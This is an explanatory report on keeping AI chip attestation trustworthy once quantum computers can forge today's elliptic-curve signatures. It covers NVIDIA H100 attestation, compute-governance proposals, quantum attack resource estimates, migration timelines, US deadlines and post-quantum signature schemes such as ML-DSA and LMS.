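# Keeping AI chip attestation secure when cryptographic algorithms fail

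## What AI chips sign and who relies on it

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Many newer chips can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. The verifier is the party or program that checks this statement and decides whether to accept it. Cloud customers already use attestations to check that a rented GPU is genuine and correctly configured before they load private data onto it. Governments may also come to use them, because several proposals for regulating AI, or for verifying a treaty about it, would have chips report where they are, how much computation they have done or which rules they are enforcing. A regulator would need to be able to trust those reports for as long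 as the chips run.

Attestation can be trusted only while nobody has a fast way to forge the chip's signatures. A large quantum computer would provide one for the algorithms in today's chips. Engineers can rewrite some of the code that makes and checks signatures, but other parts are fixed in the silicon. Keeping attestation trustworthy after an algorithm fails therefore depends partly on how the chip is designed and partly on the rules written for the verifier.

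### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. SHA-384, for example, produces a 384-bit digest whether the input is a password or a whole firmware image. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A digest can therefore stand in for the data. In attestation, a "measurement" is usually the digest of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

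In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key computes a signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The most important scheme for current chips is ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. It uses a set of points on an elliptic curve, a rule for adding them, a starting point G, and a number n, which is the number of different points reached by repeatedly adding G to itself. The private key is a secret number d below n. The public key is the point Q = dG, meaning G added to itself d times.

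The signer hashes the message to a number z, picks a fresh random number k, takes r from the x-coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (z + rd)/k, with all arithmetic modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s). The verifier knows z, r, s and Q but neither d nor k, and computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so a valid signature reproduces r. Anyone who could compute d from the public key Q could sign any message in the holder's name. On the curve P-384, where n is close to 2^384, the best known way to do this on ordinary computers takes about 2^192 steps, far beyond any conceivable machine. The hash is another possible weakness, because the message enters the formulas only through z, so a signature on one message is also valid for any other message with the same hash.

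A public key is of little use unless the verifier knows whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. That holder can sign further certificates, forming a chain that ends at a key the verifier trusts without further proof. For chips, this is the root key, the manufacturer's or authority's signing key on which trust in all device keys depends.

### One attestation on an NVIDIA GPU

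NVIDIA has published overviews of how attestation works on the H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation, but leaves many details undefined. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) therefore reconstructs the process from outside, by instrumenting the open parts of the driver and intercepting the certificates and reports that pass through it.

Attestation builds on signature checks that start when the chip powers on. The boot ROM, which is fixed at manufacture and is the first code a chip runs, checks the signature on the firmware loaded next. On the H100, the boot ROM of a small security processor checks that processor's firmware, and on boards that have one, a separate Microchip controller checks the same firmware again. The security processor then checks the first piece of firmware for the GPU's control processor, and that piece checks the next. The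 driver delivers the first piece along with hashes, public keys and signatures. A public key delivered with the firmware can't be trusted on its own, so the chip has to compare it with something it already holds. Chip makers commonly keep a hash of the permitted key in fuses, the one-time-programmable bits on a chip that hold key hashes, settings and version counters. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU therefore runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

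Every H100 also leaves the factory with its own secret in the fuses, the Device Identity Key, and a certificate for it. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the Attestation Key. At boot, it derives this key pair from the fused secret and measurements of particular firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. If that firmware is altered, the GPU derives a different key. *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of the results its verifier returns, therefore has an entry for whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. Both keys are device keys, which from here on means private signing keys that are unique to one chip and either stored as a secret inside it or derived from one.

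The verifier starts the exchange by generating a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and asking for a report. A user's summary on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes this step first, then traces the request through the driver to the GPU's control processor, which returns signed measurements. The signature must also cover the nonce, or an owner could record one good report, change the firmware and replay the recording for years.

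The H100's report holds 64 records, each with the digest of a measured component, and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. The Attestation Key signs the whole report. To check the signature, the verifier needs a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier completes these checks before it fetches the report.

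A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip made the report. To check the contents, the verifier downloads files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the firmware stored on the card, and checks the signature on each file through a second certificate chain. It then compares every measurement in the report with the allowed values, and a single mismatch causes attestation to fail. NVIDIA has warned that a legitimate repair can also cause a failure. On Hopper GPUs, a repair feature permanently switches off faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which changes the measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. An inspector who treated every failed attestation as evidence of cheating would therefore wrongly accuse some owners whose GPUs had only been repaired.

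Public descriptions differ on which of an NVIDIA GPU's internal processors signs reports. It is one processor in NVIDIA's patents and another in a 2023 talk at GTC, the company's conference. Gu and colleagues think this doesn't affect security because both processors sit inside the trusted boundary, and for a cloud customer they are right. But it matters to anyone who wants to change the algorithm, because the processor that signs determines which firmware or circuit would have to change.

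### The curve and the hash

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude encryption and authentication algorithms from the scope of their white paper. But NVIDIA's attestation guide for its network switch systems lists ECDSA on P-384 for signatures and SHA-384 for measurements, as does the previous edition (NVIDIA, 2025).

The evidence for the GPUs is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Each H100 carries an elliptic-curve key pair. NVIDIA builds the GPU driver without support for ECDSA on the standard curves P-256 and P-521, or for the newer signature schemes Ed25519 and Ed448. For key exchange, it enables P-384 but not P-256 or P-521. The signature curve is therefore almost certainly P-384. The hash is very likely SHA-384, because NVIDIA pairs it with P-384 elsewhere.

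The protocol that carries the exchange, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), could support more algorithms. SPDM is an industry standard that lets one component request certificates and signed measurements from another, and it includes a command for agreeing on algorithms. NVIDIA's network devices support that command but offer only one curve and one hash. In a version of the GPU driver's source code with copyright dates up to 2024, NVIDIA's programmers commented that other parts of the software may eventually set their own configuration, but that the code hardcodes the only supported one for now.

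Some of the remaining constraints are institutional. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announced that the H100 had passed validation at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Adding a new signature algorithm to the validated module would require new testing. NVIDIA also holds the root key. For the separate security chips in its network equipment, NVIDIA (2026) supports only certificates that descend from its own root, so a regulator could not simply install a different one.

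The verifier is the easy part to change. NVIDIA's verifier is a Python program, and the driver relies on it to check certificate chains. The driver's own routine for that check returns "true" for any chain. A regulator that wrote its own verifier could stop accepting an algorithm overnight, but the chips would still have to produce attestations using another algorithm that the verifier accepts.

### Four jobs for a signature

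The sequence above uses signatures for several purposes, and a regulator who keeps the reports adds another. These uses differ in who signs, who checks the signature, and what a forger would gain.

| What carries the signature | Who signs | Who checks | What a forger could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The manufacturer | The boot ROM, then each stage of firmware in turn | Run altered firmware on a genuine chip |
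| Certificates | The root key, or a key it has certified | The verifier | Invent chips that do not exist |
| Live attestations | The device key | The verifier, during the exchange | Report approved firmware while running something else |
| Archived records | The device key, at the time of the report | An auditor, perhaps years later | Rewrite what a chip did in the past |

Firmware signatures are the hardest to renew because the code that checks them is in the boot ROM. The manufacturer can buy new signing equipment in a week, but a chip whose boot ROM supports only one algorithm will keep accepting signatures made with it. A forged firmware signature also compromises more than the other forgeries do, because altered firmware can record false measurements of itself, which an uncompromised device key will then sign. The H100 limits this damage by deriving its attestation key from firmware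 measurements, provided that the attacker cannot alter the code that takes those measurements.

The verifier can add support for a new certificate algorithm immediately, but the certificates that chips already carry are harder to deal with because the manufacturer signed them at the factory. Signed files of reference values belong in the same group as certificates, since the manufacturer prepares them away from the chip and the verifier checks them. An attacker who forged one of these files could add the digest of altered firmware to the approved list without changing any of the chip's signatures.

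The chip itself signs a live attestation, so switching to a new algorithm requires new code on the chip and perhaps a new key. An archived record has already been signed, so a later firmware update does not protect it. If the old algorithm fails, a forged record will look the same as an honest one.

### What governance proposals would rest on them

Location checks rely on the live attestation. A server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Every millisecond the chip spends computing the signature adds 150 kilometres to that radius, so a slower algorithm makes the check less precise. The signature connects the reply to a particular chip. An owner who could forge it could use an ordinary computer in the permitted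 country to answer challenges meant for a GPU somewhere else.

The fullest design for a wider set of checks is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) developed for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A "guarantee processor" next to or inside the AI chip would check the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. Their worked example is compute accounting, which means counting the operations in a training run spread over many chips. The chips would have to authenticate one another so that none could be left out of the total or counted under a false identity. A regulator who wanted totals over months or years would need to keep the signed counts.

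Petrie and Aarne also discuss operating licences, a simpler measure that might be added to existing chips through firmware changes. The firmware would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working, and renewal could depend on evidence that past use followed the rules. Unlike in attestation, the issuer signs the licence and the chip checks it, so the chip must hold the issuer's public key and the code for its algorithm. If that algorithm fails, chip owners can forge licences.

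Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data-centre construction they expect between 2025 and 2030, and they note that AI development after 2030 may take place on the same hardware. Drawing on work by the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. Adding the features to all leading designs might take another one to four years, so chips with flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace those without it. They add that slower growth in computing power would lengthen the estimate. These figures measure when chips fall behind the frontier, but older chips keep working after that, and a rule about total computing capacity would still have to count them.

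The proposal is much less specific about cryptography than about timing. Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design requirements, including authenticated communication, protection against stolen keys, and a secure update process, but none names a signature algorithm or requires that it be replaceable. The closest is the update requirement, under which the guarantees and the logic that checks them can change if and only if enough stakeholders named in advance approve. Updates could even change the rules for accepting later updates, which would allow a new algorithm if the checking code is in firmware, but not if it is in the boot ROM. Stakeholders would presumably approve an update by signing it, so if their signatures use the failed algorithm, an attacker can approve updates too. The replacement therefore has to be installed before the algorithm fails or be signed with a different one.

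### The chip's owner as adversary

Websites use the same kinds of signatures and certificates as AI chips, and the web has replaced algorithms before, but the incentives are different. When someone connects to a bank's website, the user and the bank both want the connection to be secure, and the attacker is between them. Both install updates willingly. A public website's certificate lasts well under a year, so old algorithms disappear as certificates expire, and a site that falls behind loses visitors.

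The owner of a regulated AI chip may have the strongest motive to forge an attestation from it. The owner keeps the chip in their own building for years, probably with thousands of identical ones. In an international agreement, the owner may be a state.

NVIDIA built its attestation for confidential computing, which already covers part of this. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the adversary controls the host machine and its operating system, can rewrite the firmware stored on the card, and can unplug the GPU and move it elsewhere. Like Nertney and Mandakolathur, they exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the silicon. Both exclusions are reasonable when the person at risk is a cloud customer. A customer whose provider cuts the power will notice and take the work elsewhere, and a provider has little reason to risk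 destroying an expensive GPU to read one customer's data.

Neither holds up well for a regulator. An owner with ten thousand GPUs can afford to ruin a few dozen while learning to extract a key. For a regulator, "denial of service" also includes an owner never installing an update. This takes no skill on the H100, because the control processor's firmware comes bundled with driver releases and an owner can keep the old driver. A cloud customer can run the verifier inside a protected virtual machine on the provider's server, but a regulator needs it on a computer the owner does not control. Otherwise, the owner can change the verdict without breaking the cryptography.

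Petrie and Aarne design for this kind of opponent. They consider an enclosure that shows signs of tampering to be enough against owners who want to cheat unnoticed. Against owners who would break the rules openly, they want one that permanently disables the chip before the attacker can get at the keys. Even with these protections, the private key is only as secure as the algorithm that uses it. Once someone can compute the private key from the public key in the chip's certificate, the owner can forge reports on an ordinary computer without opening the enclosure.

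Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace a system's algorithms while it keeps working and stays secure. A downgrade attack makes a system use or accept a weaker algorithm or version than it could. On the web, the attacker is usually an outsider who interferes with a connection. The owner of an AI chip can attempt a downgrade by not installing the new algorithm, and has a reason never to install it if the verifier keeps accepting the old one to accommodate chips that have not yet switched.

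## Working out how long each signature must hold

A designer choosing signature algorithms for a new chip needs to know, for each signature, the last day anyone will rely on it and the first day someone could forge it. Service lives and record-keeping rules largely determine how long people will rely on a signature. When forgery becomes possible depends mainly on when someone builds a large enough quantum computer, and estimates of the size needed have fallen a long way since 2025.

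### From public key to private key

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Unlike a register of ordinary bits, which holds one number at a time, a register of qubits can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of many numbers, and a single calculation acts on all of them. Measuring the register yields only one of those numbers, at random, so a useful quantum algorithm has to shift the weights to make informative results likely. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to do this for the two mathematical problems behind most signatures now in use.

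For ECDSA, the attacker knows the starting point G and the public key Q = dG, and wants the private key d. The quantum computer puts two registers, a and b, into a superposition of all their possible values and computes the point aG + bQ in a third. That point equals (a + bd)G, so it stays the same whenever a rises by d and b falls by 1. The private key therefore determines how the results repeat. The computer then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which converts a repeating pattern into its frequencies, to a and b. Measuring them gives two fractions close to l/n and dl/n, with any whole-number part dropped, where l is random and n is the number of points that G generates. An ordinary computer rounds these to recover l and dl modulo n, then divides the second by the first modulo n to get d.

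RSA, an older signature scheme, fails in a similar way. Its public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Shor's algorithm picks a number g and finds the smallest positive exponent r for which g^r leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. If r is even, N divides (g^(r/2) − 1)(g^(r/2) + 1), and usually each bracket shares one prime with N, which the attacker can extract with ordinary arithmetic. If that doesn't work, the attacker tries another g.

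Either attack needs only the public key, which the owner can read from the certificates or, for firmware, from the driver. Some cryptocurrency users can publish only a hash of their public key until they spend their coins, but a verifier needs the key itself to check a signature.

Hash functions resist quantum attacks much better. The best known quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, cuts a search through M possibilities to about √M steps, and spreading the search over many machines helps very little (Żarski, Miszczak et al., 2026, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*). Finding an input with a given SHA-384 digest would still take about 2^192 steps. The firmware digests in an attestation therefore remain sound, but the signature that connects them to a chip fails.

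### How large a machine the attack needs

Qubits make frequent errors, so designs for large quantum computers combine hundreds of physical qubits into each logical qubit, which is reliable enough to calculate with. The other main resource the attack needs is Toffoli gates, which are basic operations on three qubits. Their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

An earlier estimate found that a quantum computer would need about 20 million physical qubits to break 2048-bit RSA in eight hours. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to 897,864 physical qubits, which make up 1,399 logical qubits. The smaller machine would take longer, but less than a week. Both estimates assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong, so the improvement came from better algorithms and error correction, not from more optimistic assumptions about hardware.

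Elliptic curves use much shorter keys than RSA, and a smaller quantum computer could break them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by a Google-led team, describes two designs for an attack on the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. It estimates that one needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. Assuming 15 microseconds per gate, the first would take 23 minutes and the second 18. Half of the computation doesn't depend on the victim's public key, so a machine that had done that half in advance could finish 12 or 9 minutes after receiving the key.

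The team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof that lets anyone confirm that a circuit of the stated size adds points correctly on 9,000 random inputs, without seeing the circuit. The logical qubit and gate counts are therefore well supported. The physical qubit count is less certain because it assumes that engineers can build a version of Google's 105-qubit processor several thousand times larger without increasing its error rate.

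According to Żarski and colleagues, an independent team published an open construction in June that needs comparable resources. A public contest called ECDSA.fail then invited improvements to the circuit for a single point addition, which accounts for nearly all of the computation, and scored entries by multiplying logical qubits by Toffoli gates. Entrants had cut that product by 86% by November, when Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) published *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, which splits the attack into 102 short runs. Each run needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, against about 39 million gates for the single-run design they compare it with. A short run leaves less time for an error to spoil the result, so a less reliable computer could carry it out. The total computation is nearly nine times what they allow for the single-run design, even though that allowance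 includes three attempts. At the gate speed Babbush and colleagues assume, the 102 runs would take about five hours. That is too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment, but the delay would matter little to an attacker trying to recover a manufacturer's root key.

Nobody has a machine close to this size. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies, estimates that the best hardware in mid-2026 had 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and that other machines had at most about 100 logical qubits. The Google-led design needs at least 400 times as many physical qubits, all working together under error correction for the whole run.

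### What the 384-bit curve adds

These figures are for 256-bit curves, while NVIDIA's GPUs almost certainly sign on P-384. The longer key raises the best known attack on an ordinary computer from about 2^128 steps to about 2^192, but it adds very little protection against Shor's algorithm. The circuits of Babbush and colleagues use about 4.5 logical qubits for each bit of the key, or roughly 1,730 at 384 bits. In *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder*, Gu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated the resources needed by a less efficient design at several key sizes. Going from 256 to 384 bits raises that design's Toffoli gate count from 1.33 billion to 4.20 billion, a factor of about 3.2, and its qubit count by about half.

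If the Google-led circuits scale in the same way, breaking a P-384 key would take about an hour on a machine of perhaps 750,000 physical qubits, compared with about twenty minutes for the smaller curve. Anyone who can break the smaller curve will therefore probably be able to break P-384 soon afterwards. Gershteyn and Alber reach the same conclusion about a 381-bit curve used by Ethereum.

Those times are for fast hardware such as superconducting qubits. Computers built from trapped ions or neutral atoms run 100 to 1,000 times slower, so breaking the same key might take them between four days and six weeks. The difference matters for Bitcoin, because a thief may have only ten minutes before the network records a payment. But a chip's identity key and its manufacturer's root key stay the same for years, so even the slowest of these machines would be fast enough to break them.

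### Forging signatures and decrypting recorded data

Most public warnings about quantum computers concern secrets. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a suitable machine exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later", so anything that must stay secret until 2045 may already be compromised. Signatures don't have this problem, because a forger can't act until the attack exists. If a regulator checks a location report in 2028 and finds it genuine, a quantum computer built in 2036 can't invalidate that check. Stored reports are a partial exception, because a later forger could give a new report an old date.

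The extra time is less useful than it seems. An organisation worried about harvested traffic can often install new software this year, but a boot ROM made this year will trust the same algorithm until the chip is scrapped. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has a separate phrase, "trust now, exploit later", for a threat to existing systems. The phrase describes a chip designer's position well.

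What a forger gains depends on whose key they recover. An owner who recovers the Device Identity Key of one H100 can certify a new attestation key and use an ordinary computer to answer attestation requests as that GPU. Doing the same for ten thousand GPUs requires ten thousand private keys, which would take a quantum computer nearly fourteen months at an hour each. Babbush and colleagues note that an attacker can recover several keys in one run by reusing part of the computation, so the total could be lower, but the time needed still rises with the number of chips.

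Breaking a root key of the same size also takes an hour. An attacker who has it can issue valid certificates for any number of nonexistent chips and generate their private keys on a laptop. It is more useful for cheating to issue a second certificate for a real chip, with the right serial number but a different key, so that software can answer in the chip's place. A verifier that checks only the certificate chain would accept both kinds of forgery. Checking each key against a list of known chips' public keys would stop them, and the attacker would again have to break device keys one by one.

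The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is about as valuable as the root key, because an attacker who has it can sign altered firmware for every chip whose boot ROM trusts it. In both cases the attacker needs the quantum computer only once and can do the rest on ordinary hardware. Time on the earliest machines will be scarce, so a state that had one would probably use it on keys like these. The manufacturer might not know to revoke the key, because an attacker who computes it from the public key never touches the manufacturer's systems and so leaves none of the traces that a theft might. Root and firmware keys therefore need a wider safety margin than device keys.

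### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years protection must last, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old algorithm. If x + y is greater than z, people will still depend on the old algorithm after an attacker can break it.

Mosca's test is best known from encryption, where x is how long the data must remain secret. For signatures, y can be the time until the last new commitment to the old algorithm, and x how long somebody relies on that commitment afterwards. For example, selling a chip commits everyone to the firmware-signing algorithm in its boot ROM, and signing a report commits its later readers to the algorithm of the device key.

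The table uses an example chip whose design is final at the end of 2027. The manufacturer sells it until the end of 2030, each chip runs for eight years, and the regulator needs the records for ten years after that. The last chip therefore retires at the end of 2038, and the last record expires at the end of 2048. For each of the four signature jobs, the table gives y + x, counted from the end of 2027. One column assumes that chips in use keep the old algorithm for attestation. The other assumes that the manufacturer gives every chip a certified key under a new algorithm (re-enrolment) by the end of 2032, and that the verifier then rejects the old algorithm.

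| Signature job | Chips keep the old algorithm | All chips re-enrol by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3 + 8 = 11 years, to 2038 | 3 + 8 = 11 years, to 2038 |
| Certificates | 3 + 8 = 11 years, to 2038 | 5 + 0 = 5 years, to 2032 |
| Live attestations | 11 + 0 = 11 years, to 2038 | 5 + 0 = 5 years, to 2032 |
| Archived records | 11 + 10 = 21 years, to 2048 | 5 + 10 = 15 years, to 2042 |

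Live attestations have an x of practically zero because each one answers a fresh nonce and is useless as a live check a few seconds later, so all of their exposure comes from y. Archived records have an x of ten years. Even after a quick migration, the regulator will still rely for that long on reports that chips have already signed, unless it protects them in some other way.

Re-enrolment doesn't protect firmware, because the boot ROM in a chip sold in 2030 will still accept signatures made with the old algorithm in 2038, whatever anyone installs in between. This also weakens the entries for certificates and live attestations, because a genuine chip running forged firmware would sign false reports with its new key. The 2032 dates are safe only if the boot ROM's algorithm holds until 2038, and the manufacturer has to choose that algorithm before the design is final.

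There is only a range of opinion on z. Gershteyn and Alber combine a model of hardware progress with surveys of experts, and estimate the chance that a code-breaking machine exists at about one in six by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. Their 80% range starts at roughly 2032, which implies a chance of about one in ten by then. A regulator who could tolerate a one-in-ten risk would therefore set z at five years from the end of 2027. With that value, only certificates and live attestations pass, and only with re-enrolment. The risk is between one in six and 30% by 2038, and probably about even by 2048.

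These numbers are uncertain. The surveys centre on 2038 to 2040 and the hardware model on about 2052, and Gershteyn and Alber weight the two equally, having no principled reason to prefer either. The 2035 figure is 8% if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and 24% if they get three-quarters. Their model also assumes that the size of the required machine halves every 4 to 20 years. That looks slow compared with progress in 2026, although most of the recent savings have been in gates, and the number of logical qubits has stayed near 1,200. Forecasts of this kind also leave out the possibility that new mathematics will break the curves on ordinary computers, and a government that built the first machine might well keep it secret.

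### How long migration takes

The example is optimistic about y because it assumes that the manufacturer has a replacement on sale by the end of 2030 and that every chip in use switches within two years of that. Past migrations have been much slower. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, traces the replacement of the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. DES dated from 1977 and had a 56-bit key, which computers eventually became fast enough to find by trying every possibility. In 1999 NIST introduced Triple DES, which applies DES with two or three keys, as a stopgap. A better algorithm, AES, followed in 2001, but NIST did not disallow Triple DES until 2024, 23 years later. The hash function SHA-1 is taking longer still. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than its designers intended, NIST told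 agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, and full withdrawal is now due by the end of 2030.

NIST published its main post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. A migration as slow as the one from Triple DES would end in 2047. NIST estimates that past migrations took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption. At that pace, this one would end between 2034 and 2044. If chip makers were still selling the old boot ROM in 2034, the firmware algorithm would have to last until 2042 instead of 2038.

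There are reasons to expect AI chips to move to new algorithms faster than users of Triple DES did. Triple DES was slow to disappear partly because nobody had a practical attack on it, and because a great many organisations had to change working equipment. Only a few companies design data-centre AI chips, and a regulator with its own verifier can set one deadline for everyone. Gershteyn and Alber think Bitcoin and Ethereum could migrate by 2029 to 2031 if they started promptly in 2026, and they regard governance as the main obstacle. But those systems can change their signatures through software, and most of their users want the change to succeed. Software updates cannot change a chip's boot ROM, and the owner of a regulated chip may prefer to keep an algorithm whose signatures are about to become forgeable.

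### The official deadlines

The US government has set deadlines for its own systems, which affect chip makers through government purchasing. On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). It covers high-value assets and high-impact systems, roughly those in which a failure would do the most damage. Agencies must use post-quantum methods for key establishment, the step that sets up encryption, by 31 December 2030, and for signatures by 31 December 2031. The earlier deadline for key establishment makes sense because recorded traffic is already at risk and signatures are not. The order also calls for a proposed rule requiring certain government contractors to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030, and directs NIST to speed up the validation of cryptographic modules, which a chip maker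 would need for a new signature algorithm.

National security systems have separate, stricter deadlines. New commercial equipment for them must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, according to ExecutiveGov, and by 2030 agencies will phase out older equipment that can't run those algorithms. In December 2026 the NSA also warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust are especially hard to update, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reported.

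NIST IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), sets out the broader schedule. NIST published the final version on 27 October 2026, two years after the draft. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. A system's owner may keep using a deprecated algorithm after assessing the risk, but may not use a disallowed one for the purpose in question (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The dates apply to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, so P-384 gets no extra time for its longer keys (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

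None of this binds a private data centre or a foreign government, and the deadlines are not predictions of when a quantum computer will arrive. But a curve-only chip would fit them badly. An example chip sold at the end of 2030 would reach the order's signature deadline after one year of service and NIST's final cut-off after five, with three years of its working life left. An AI regulator that adopted the 2035 date would have to re-enrol those chips, replace them or make an exception for them. The date would also do little to protect the archive of signed reports. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* describes disallowance as a ban on using an algorithm to apply new protection, and at the end of 2035 auditors would still need to be able to trust some of the example chips' existing reports for up to ten more years.

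## Choosing post-quantum signature algorithms

The US deadlines cover when to stop using elliptic curves, but a designer also has to choose a replacement. NIST has published standards for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, approved LMS and XMSS in 2020, and is preparing a standard for FN-DSA. ML-DSA and FN-DSA depend on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS are hash-based signatures, whose security depends only on a hash function. The distinction became more important in 2026, when AI models found new attacks on lattice problems. None of these attacks breaks a scheme in use, but some of the example chip's signatures have to stay secure until 2048.

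### Signatures from lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It is described by a basis, a set of vectors whose whole-number multiples add up to reach every point. Each lattice has many bases. A basis of short vectors makes it easy to find a lattice point close to any position, but with only long vectors, the best practical methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

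FN-DSA, which its designers called Falcon, uses this directly. The private key is a basis of short vectors, and the public key describes the same lattice without revealing those vectors. The signer hashes the message to a position in space and uses the short vectors to find a lattice point near it. The signature is, in effect, the small gap between the hashed position and that lattice point. The verifier checks that the gap is small and that it leads from the hashed position to a lattice point.

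Always choosing the point that simple rounding gives would be unsafe, because after enough signatures the gaps would reveal the shape of the short basis. In 2006 Phong Nguyen and Oded Regev used this leak to recover the private key of an earlier scheme from a few hundred signatures. FN-DSA therefore uses floating-point arithmetic to pick at random among several nearby points, with carefully calibrated probabilities. Small rounding errors or timing variations can expose the key, so signing is hard to implement safely on a chip.

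ML-DSA uses only whole numbers. Its private key is a pair of lists, s and e, whose entries are polynomials with 256 coefficients. In the strongest version, ML-DSA-87, every coefficient lies between −2 and 2. The public key is a random matrix A together with t = As + e, where all arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. Without e, anyone could recover s by solving linear equations. The small errors in e make every known method of recovering s impractically slow. Recovering s from A and t is known as the module learning with errors problem.

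To sign, the chip picks a random list y with larger but still limited coefficients. It computes Ay, keeps only the leading digits, and hashes them with the message to get a challenge c, a polynomial whose coefficients are 0, 1 or −1. It then computes z = y + cs, and the signature is essentially c and z. The verifier computes Az − ct, which equals Ay − ce. Since ce is small, its leading digits match those of Ay, and hashing them with the message gives c again. A forger would have to find a z with small coefficients that satisfies the equation, which is another hard lattice problem.

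Some values of z would reveal something about s, so the chip discards them and starts again with a new y. ML-DSA-87 takes about four attempts on average, and about one signature in twenty takes more than ten. This variation makes location checks less precise when they time a signed reply. If a signature usually took a GPU's security processor 5 milliseconds but sometimes took 15, the verifier would have to allow 15 milliseconds for signing, which adds 2,250 kilometres to the radius within which the chip could be. A protocol could avoid this by timing a short reply based on a secret value that the chip had committed to in advance, and having the chip sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

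Both schemes use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers defines a whole block of a matrix through the rules for multiplying polynomials. This keeps keys small and signing fast. An unstructured lattice would need a much larger public key but would not have this structure for an attacker to exploit.

### Signatures from hashes

LMS, short for Leighton-Micali signatures, builds a signature from chains of hashes. In the version the NSA recommends, the signer reduces the message to a 24-byte digest and adds two bytes of checksum. For each of the 26 bytes, the signer holds a random secret value and hashes it 255 times in a row. Hashing the ends of the 26 chains together gives a public key.

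To sign a byte with the value 100, the signer reveals the value 100 steps along that byte's chain. The verifier hashes it another 155 times and should arrive at the end of the chain. Nobody can go backwards, because that would mean inverting the hash function, but anyone can go forwards and turn a signature on 100 into one on 101. The checksum prevents this forgery. It is the total number of steps remaining on the 24 message chains, so raising a message byte lowers the checksum, and the forger would have to go backwards on one checksum chain.

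A set of chains can safely sign only one message. LMS therefore generates many sets, about a million in a typical configuration, and combines their public keys in a tree of hashes. It hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, level by level, until after 20 levels a single value remains, which is the LMS public key. A signature consists of the revealed chain values and the 20 neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute that public key. XMSS, the Extended Merkle Signature Scheme, works in much the same way, but with shorter chains and extra random values mixed into each hash.

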